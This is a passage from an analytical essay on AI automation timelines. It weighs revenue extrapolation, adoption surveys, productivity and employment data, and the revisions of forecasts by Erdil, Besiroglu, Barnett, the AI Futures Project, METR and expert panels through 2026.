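Customers' spending on AI has been catching up with spending on chips, though. By the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia's revenue was about four times that of the two labs, down from twelve times a year earlier. If only investors' hopes were driving the chip boom, that ratio should have stayed high or risen. A crash could still happen, as it did to Internet companies whose services people wanted, but so far much of the demand investors expected has arrived.

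### Revenue and ability

The $20 trillion target measures what AI earns once employers have adopted it, which may be long after it can do every remote job. If AI could first do all these jobs in 2035 and employers took ten years to adopt it, the revenue method would correctly predict the income in 2045 but date the milestone ten years too late. Using Nvidia's revenue reduces this error, because companies buy chips before they have customers for everything those chips could do. No one knows how much these early purchases offset the delay in adoption.

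The curves also hold only if there is no software-only singularity. The revenue figures aren't evidence against one, because they would look much the same beforehand whether or not one was coming.

The most serious difficulty is the price of automated work. Erdil's target assumes that AI companies will collect about as much as employers now pay in wages. But when machines make something much more cheaply, competition usually passes most of the saving on to customers. Woodruff estimates that AI already costs about 3 percent as much as human labour on software tasks. If the same were true of all remote work and employers bought no more of it than they do now, complete automation would bring in $600 billion a year. Nvidia will pass that figure in the spring of 2027 if its revenue keeps doubling every year, and hardly anyone expects AI to be able to do all remote work by then.

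At a tenth of current wages, the target would be $2 trillion. Nvidia would reach that in late 2028 with no further slowdown and in mid-2029 on the 30 percent curve, so Erdil's choice of curve would hardly matter.

Lower prices might not reduce revenue much, because customers would buy more. A small shop that would never pay a lawyer $400 to read its lease might pay $12. If the price of remote work fell by 97 percent and customers bought 33 times as much, AI companies would earn the same $20 trillion. A shortage of chips would also keep prices closer to wages. But nobody knows how much more legal advice, accounting or software the world would buy at a thirtieth of the price, so nobody can say how much AI companies would earn if remote work were fully automated.

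## How fast the economy takes up AI

A date based on revenue depends on how quickly employers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that adoption also affects how quickly AI improves, because wide use supplies the data, money and industrial capacity used to build each new generation of systems.

### Why AI needs the rest of the economy

Patel asked why AI could not build its own economy in a desert, with robot factories making more robot factories while shops and restaurants elsewhere carried on as before. Erdil found this more plausible than a software-only singularity, but inefficient. The chip industry buys materials and machines from all over the world, and a desert city would have to reproduce that network or keep trading with it. He accepted that growth could drive further growth in an area much smaller than the whole world, though probably not in a single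 city.

Widespread use also matters because it produces training data. Today's models learned from text that people put on the internet over about 30 years. Erdil expects new abilities to require similarly large records of real use, which are easiest to collect when many people use AI. OpenAI already collects such data on a small scale when it shows a ChatGPT user two answers and asks which is better.

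His historical example is the light bulb. Thomas Edison tried many filaments before finding one that worked well, but around 1880 American homes had no electricity, so he also had to build power stations and lines before anyone could use the bulb.

Adoption should speed up if it feeds further progress in this way, so the authors reject the straight-line forecasts that put full automation a century or more away. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, saved 2.1 percent of American working hours in August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out. At that average pace, saving the rest would take about another 175 years, but if the saving doubled every year, it would take less than six. Time saved is only a rough measure of automation. There is also no sign of doubling yet, as the estimate for May was slightly higher,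 at 2.2 percent.

### Whether people will resist

Erdil thinks the pressure to allow AI into ordinary workplaces should be much stronger than the pressure to loosen rules on housing, nuclear power or supersonic flight. Looser rules on any of these would be useful, but he thinks the gains would be small compared with those from automating labour. Some forecasters imagine AI advancing inside a few laboratories because they expect law and politics to keep it out of ordinary workplaces. Erdil thinks they overestimate the resistance because they are generalising from these three industries.

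Besiroglu expects many voters to benefit. A large share of Americans own homes or have retirement savings, and he thinks both would rise enormously in value. Displaced workers might also find other jobs at high wages, at least for a while. Erdil expects some countries to be more permissive than others and to pull ahead, as the early industrial countries did.

But large gains don't guarantee political support. New housing in an expensive city is very valuable, but existing residents often block it because they put up with the construction while other people get the homes. AI could likewise make a country much richer and still face opposition from everyone who expected to lose from it. The gains would be big enough to compensate those people, but someone would have to agree to fund the compensation.

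Competition between countries is a better argument, since a government that kept AI out would risk falling behind in wealth and military power. Even so, Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection to explosive growth, because the world has held back from some technologies, such as human cloning. He thinks AI would be harder to restrain because it is more valuable, but he would not call it unreasonable to give a 10 to 20 percent chance that global rules will slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth.

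Erdil expects companies to adapt quickly once AI can do a whole job. They already know how to take on new staff, and even in a difficult job a recruit may become productive within six months. He thinks AI has spread more slowly than that mostly because it can do only parts of jobs, so companies have to reorganise the remaining work around it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects are held back mainly by how slowly people and institutions change, and that better models won't remove this constraint. They call this view "AI as normal technology". In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they apply it to software engineering, the profession where AI is most advanced.

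They describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, then design and write it, then test it and take responsibility for the result. AI has greatly reduced the work in the middle step. A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. These figures are consistent if writing code used to be about a quarter of the work behind a release. Making that quarter eight times faster, with everything else unchanged, would raise output by 28 percent.

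Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has caused mass layoffs. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder cited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether automation played a part. By late May only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, although companies may be reluctant to admit that automation contributed. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made them because of AI they were already using.

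So far, none of this contradicts Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, who also say that coding is a small part of an engineer's job. The two groups disagree about what happens when AI can do the rest. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expect AI to learn to plan and coordinate too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once a company can leave a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision no longer gives any of them an advantage and people turn their judgement to harder questions. They also think that society can choose to keep people accountable for AI's work through laws and professional norms, and that liability law already does much of this.

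Evidence from 2026 can't settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that engineers still check AI's code partly because it is unreliable. We therefore don't know what employers would do with AI that seldom made mistakes. A better test would be a profession in which AI had become as reliable as people at the whole job. If employers still kept people in charge there for years, Erdil's comparison of adopting AI to onboarding a recruit would look badly wrong.

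### Wide but shallow use

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to more than two-thirds, mainly because they count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of employers every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the national results, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks them down by company size. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from the company Ramp, which cover only businesses whose transactions Ramp can see (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

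Harvard's tracker covers only generative AI use among workers, while the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers workers who have ever used AI on the job for one of 11 tasks.

| Source and date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | US employers using AI in any part of the business | 25% |
| Census Bureau, average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | The same, for companies with 250 or more employees | 41% |
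| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in its records that paid for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| Harvard's tracker, August 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers who have ever used AI on the job | 55% |

The employer survey is the best guide to the trend, but only since November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. With that change, the share of businesses saying yes jumped from about 10 percent to over 17 percent. It then rose by almost 8 percentage points in a year. At that rate, half of American employers would be using AI by early 2030. In October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in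 the question to comply with an executive order, but the new wording has had no obvious effect on the answers.

Employers predicted their own adoption of AI well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that at the turn of the year employers expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent within six months. The share was 21.8 percent in late July.

A company can count as an AI user while hardly changing how it works. According to the working paper, 57 percent of the businesses that used AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66 percent used it only to help people with their tasks. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

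Workers' use is similarly limited, with generative AI taking up 5.3 percent of their hours in August 2026. Together with the tracker's estimate of time saved, this implies that an hour with AI saves about 24 minutes. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI in May, up from 40.7 percent the previous November. The share fell to 40.5 percent in August. Either growth has stalled or the survey is too noisy to measure changes over a few months.

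Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Even people doing very similar work differ a lot in how much they use it, which suggests that the technology's limits are not the only thing holding adoption back.

The time savings are even more uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that the 9 percent of workers who say AI saves them at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. Some of them probably have jobs that suit AI unusually well, and people are not very good at estimating how long a task would otherwise have taken. But if many more workers could save a full day a week with existing tools, adoption can grow a lot before AI's abilities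 limit it. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that habits and organisations are slowing adoption.

### Productivity and jobs

National statistics show little sign of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 1.9 percent between 1988 and 2022. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher annualised rate for that quarter alone, but one quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

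An effect of the size workers report would be hard to see in these figures anyway. If people used all the time they saved to produce more, output would grow by an extra 2.1 percent over nearly four years, or about half a percentage point a year. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, a similar annual rate, though nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three.

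Employers also report very few job losses. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest answers, from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent said AI had increased employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced employment and 95.7 percent reported no change. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the answers were almost the same two years earlier and similar for businesses of all sizes.

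This is only partly reassuring. Businesses that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts, so losses may grow as businesses use AI more. Also, a business that hires fewer people because of AI may not think of AI as having changed its employment.

To detect slower hiring, researchers have to estimate how many people would have had jobs without AI. Federal Reserve economists, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, did this for coders, whom they defined by skills instead of job titles. They found that since ChatGPT's release, coder employment had still grown, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that would leave roughly 9 percent fewer jobs. The study omits self-employed people, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses. It is still the clearest sign here that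 AI is affecting employment in an exposed occupation. Surveys about layoffs and counts of redundancies would have missed this effect.

### Job losses and public opinion

In its March 2025 essay, Epoch AI predicted that AI's effects would be "diffuse and salient" well before AI transformed the economy. Automation would spread through many kinds of work instead of staying mostly in research, and most people would notice it, above all because large numbers of workers would lose their jobs. Epoch AI concluded that politicians should not expect public opinion to stay the same until transformative AI arrived, because waves of job losses would change it first.

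The first half of the prediction has held up reasonably well. People in a wide range of occupations use AI, though mostly for a small part of the day. Evidence from employers suggests that the waves of job losses have not come.

People are already anxious about AI and jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, and employers have encouraged this. In one survey they cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people take it better than financial trouble. The public could therefore turn against AI over job losses it did not cause, before it has caused many.

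The essay predicts a profound shift in opinion but does not say in which direction, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. A month later, Erdil told Patel that it was far from obvious that unemployment would make AI unpopular, and that reactions in different countries would be hard to forecast.

Workers don't seem to expect large job losses at their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expect AI to raise employment there by 0.5 percent over the next three years, while executives expect it to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Even the executives' figure is far too small to count as a wave of job losses. Epoch AI's prediction that job losses would change people's minds remains largely untested, because those losses have not happened.

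## The probabilities the authors state, and how forecasts have moved since

Erdil's median date for AI that can do remote work has moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years. The earlier date comes from a November 2023 written debate published by Habryka, Ajeya Cotra and colleagues. Erdil, Cotra (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Erdil's median was 40 years, Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was 4.

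Most of the figures below were given as a number of years, which the table converts to dates.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI can replace 99 percent of the jobs then fully remote | median about 2063 | Habryka and colleagues |
| Erdil, November 2023 | Humanity uses 1,000 times as much energy | median 2177 | Habryka and colleagues |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI can do any job that people could in principle do remotely | median about 2055 | Erdil and Barnett |
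| Erdil, March 2025 | US or world growth above 5 percent for a couple of years running | median about 2060 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Barnett, March 2025 | The same growth | median 2035 to 2040 | Erdil and Barnett |
| Barnett, March 2025 | Growth above 30 percent | median 2045 or slightly later | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do literally everything in remote work | median about 2045 | Patel |
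| Besiroglu, April 2025 | The same | five years, or 20 percent, sooner: about 2040 | Patel |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work within ten years | about 30 percent | Erdil |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Within ten years, AI algorithms improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while computing power at most doubles | about 10 percent | Erdil |
| Besiroglu, April 2025 | OpenAI earns $100 billion in revenue, no deadline stated | about 40 percent | Patel |
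| Erdil, November 2026 | "Full automation" | median 2040 | Patel's later debate |

Erdil's four dates for remote work refer to slightly different milestones. The 2023 question required AI to be able to do 99 percent of jobs, and the April 2025 version requires all of them. A stricter milestone should come later, so he has probably shortened his timeline by more than the change in dates.

### Why Erdil's date came forward

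In 2023, Erdil distrusted arguments for extreme conclusions because he doubted he could judge them well. Cotra and Kokotajlo relied on models in which AI's abilities depend mainly on computing power. Erdil thought there was a 50 percent chance that, 30 years later, he would say a model of this kind by Tom Davidson had captured most of what mattered. If it had, he would roughly have agreed with Cotra's estimate of 13 years. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait.

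A simple calculation shows how this could produce a median of 40 years. Suppose the computing-power model has a 50 percent chance of being right, and automation within 40 years is 80 percent likely if it is right and 20 percent likely if it is wrong. The overall chance of automation within 40 years is then 50 percent. Much of the gap between Erdil and Cotra therefore came from how much each trusted the model, and they disagreed less about what it implied.

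Erdil also thought Kokotajlo left too little room for things to go wrong. He cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that this is a bad reason to adjust a trend, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because projects tend to run late. The same objection applies to the slowdown Erdil later built into his revenue forecast, though there he could point to the dotcom precedent.

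By March 2025 he had shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, mostly because the AI labs' revenue was higher than he had expected. In 2023 he had thought a leading lab might take in $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade. By late 2026, three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic each had annualized revenue in that range. He had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but he considered that progress nearly irrelevant to the economy.

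In April 2025 Erdil's forecast fell from 30 years to 20. Part of the drop may come from the broader definition he used in March, but he did not explain the rest. His forecasts differed by ten years when made about a month apart, which suggests that a gap of a few years between his forecast and someone else's means little.

In March, Barnett asked Erdil whether he should "update all the way", since a forecaster who keeps moving towards earlier dates and expects to do so again should move now. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to reveal a bias. He has since moved his forecast earlier twice more, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss. The pattern is still suggestive at most, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight.

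### What 30 percent in ten years implies

Erdil's median and his 30 percent fit together. Suppose the chance of full automation is 3.5 percent in every year that it has not yet happened. The chance that it happens within *n* years is then 1 − 0.965^*n*, which gives:

| Years from April 2025 | Chance of full automation by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 percent |
| 10 | 30 percent |
| 20 | 51 percent |
| 30 | 66 percent |
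| 40 | 76 percent |

This is only an illustration, because Erdil did not publish a year-by-year curve for this forecast. His real curve probably starts lower, since AI in April 2025 was too far from doing every remote job to have a 3.5 percent chance of doing so within a year. If only 10 percent of his probability fell in the first five years, the next five would have to contain 20 percent. The illustration is still consistent with another estimate he gave in March 2025, that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly more than 10 percent.

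Erdil tied the 30 percent to the case in which AI revenue growth does not slow. He thought this case plausible enough that anyone using his forecast to plan a career or draft a law would have to prepare for it.

His 10 percent for a sudden acceleration in software presumably overlaps with the 30 percent, because such an acceleration could also bring full automation within ten years. He does not say how large the overlap is.

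The 10 percent estimate also implies more confidence in his arguments against a software-only singularity than he expressed. He called those arguments weak and gave the singularity about even odds if they fail. If the singularity is impossible when they hold, an overall chance of 10 percent means that they have an 80 percent chance of holding. The mismatch may be smaller, because a weaker or later acceleration would not count towards the 10 percent.

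### Separate forecasts for economic growth

In March 2025 Barnett expected AI with the abilities needed for explosive growth in 10 to 15 years, or perhaps sooner, but he expected economic growth above 30 percent only in 20 years or slightly more. The dates differ because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would make the economy grow that fast.

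His numbers are consistent. If explosive growth is 75 percent likely once the AI exists, its overall chance reaches one half when the chance that the AI exists reaches two-thirds. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median wait of 12.5 years, that takes about 20 years.

Erdil expected even 5 percent economic growth to come about five years after AI could do any job that can be done remotely. On these figures, AI could fully automate office work while growth stayed within the range that fast-developing countries have already achieved.

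His 2023 forecast for energy was slower still. He expected humanity to be using 1,000 times as much energy by 2177, which implies average growth of about 4.6 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take only 26 years. The late date makes sense if Erdil doubted that explosive growth would happen at all, and in the same year he and Besiroglu gave it only about even odds of happening this century.

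### Revisions since April 2025

Erdil is the only one of the three known to have revised his date. By November 2026 he had moved his median from 2045 to 2040, which shortened his median wait from 20 years to between 13 and 14. That is equivalent to raising the yearly chance from 3.5 percent to about 5 percent. If he had kept the yearly chance constant, his median wait would have stayed at 20 years for as long as the event hadn't happened, so after a year and a half his median date would have been a year and a half later.

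Neither Besiroglu nor Barnett appears to have published a new date for the automation of remote work. Erdil and colleagues' May 2025 essay on software engineering contains no date or probability. *ai startup mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a second-hand summary of a New York Times interview, reports that Mechanize's founders thought automating all labour could take 10 to 30 years. That range includes physical work, so it isn't a revision of their forecasts for remote work.

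FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by Erdil, Besiroglu and 12 other people or groups, together with its own. Most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu's did not. So the authors made the same arguments for their 2025 dates, but they did not all revise their forecasts in the same direction to reach them.

### What moved other forecasters in 2026

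FutureSearch found that several well-known forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025, including Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland at the AI Futures Project, but that everyone in its comparison who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. A companion post, *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026), explains that following individuals avoids shifts in the average that occur only because different people are answering. It also acknowledges stretching some definitions, for example by treating a "superhuman coder" as roughly equal to AI that can do 99 percent of remote work.

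Much of the change came from programming. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

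Their two main reasons were that AI was completing longer programming tasks and that they now thought the length of these tasks was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed what he thought an automated coder would need to do. He had required an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to reduce that to one year. With a doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A sizeable part of his revision therefore depended on his judgement of how much ability is enough, which no measurement had settled.

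Ryan Greenblatt likewise raised his estimate for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Much of his evidence concerned software whose correctness is easy to check, where proponents of the economic-integration case would also expect fast progress.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two methods to their model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates revenue, as Erdil does, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. They wanted alternatives to extrapolating task length because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer. Erdil makes a similar complaint about benchmarks. They preferred the speed-up method to the revenue method, and their forecast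 dates became only slightly earlier.

A report by METR in early November had a much larger effect. METR investigated Anthropic from inside the company and estimated that it was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company told investors it "may imminently meet". Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

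Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Even in their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4 percent. They then projected the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

These results are less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. At the bottom of METR's range, the acceleration caused by AI would be only about 1.2-fold. The February 2027 date comes from a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and which was then adjusted to fit the new figure. Still, an acceleration of this size is a problem for anyone who expected AI to contribute little to research before it had spread through the economy, though it is far smaller than the acceleration to which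 Erdil gave a 10 percent chance.

### Comparing the milestones

The forecasts of 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
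| Greenblatt, April | Full automation of AI research | just under 30 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil, November | "Full automation" | median 2040 |
| Expert panel, April to May | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80 percent before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters, April to May | The same | 80 percent before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |

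The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition requires AI to beat those professionals on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that such AI exists. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

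The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on the event happening this century, which they gave an 80 percent chance. On the same condition, they gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the inputs are medians of different people's answers.

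Erdil's 2040 forecast is therefore more than 15 years earlier than that of the typical expert on this panel. Some of the gap comes from the panel's stricter conditions, such as requiring AI to beat the best tenth of professionals. Erdil's milestone is harder in another respect, because it also requires AI to succeed at the remaining 10 percent of tasks.

The panel's forecasts have moved much less than the AI Futures Project's. Panel members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The panel also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured Claude Mythos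 Preview at just over three hours. All the answers predate METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel's next forecasts may give earlier dates.

Comparing single dates also understates how much forecasters agree. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts was 2030, but his 80 percent interval extended beyond 2050 and included Erdil's date of 2045.

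By November the forecasts overlapped less. Lifland and colleagues say that AI that beats top experts could automate all white-collar work, so their milestone is close to Erdil's. They give probabilities of 35 to 65 percent that it arrives before 2028. Erdil's median of 2040 implies about 6 percent by then, assuming a constant yearly chance.

Whether such AI arrives by the end of 2027 will therefore provide some evidence about who is right, but perhaps less than people expect. Suppose someone now finds the two views equally credible and takes the AI Futures Project's view to imply a 50 percent chance of such AI before 2028. If it arrives by then, they should become about 90 percent confident in that view. If it does not, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, they should still give that view about a 35 percent chance of being right.
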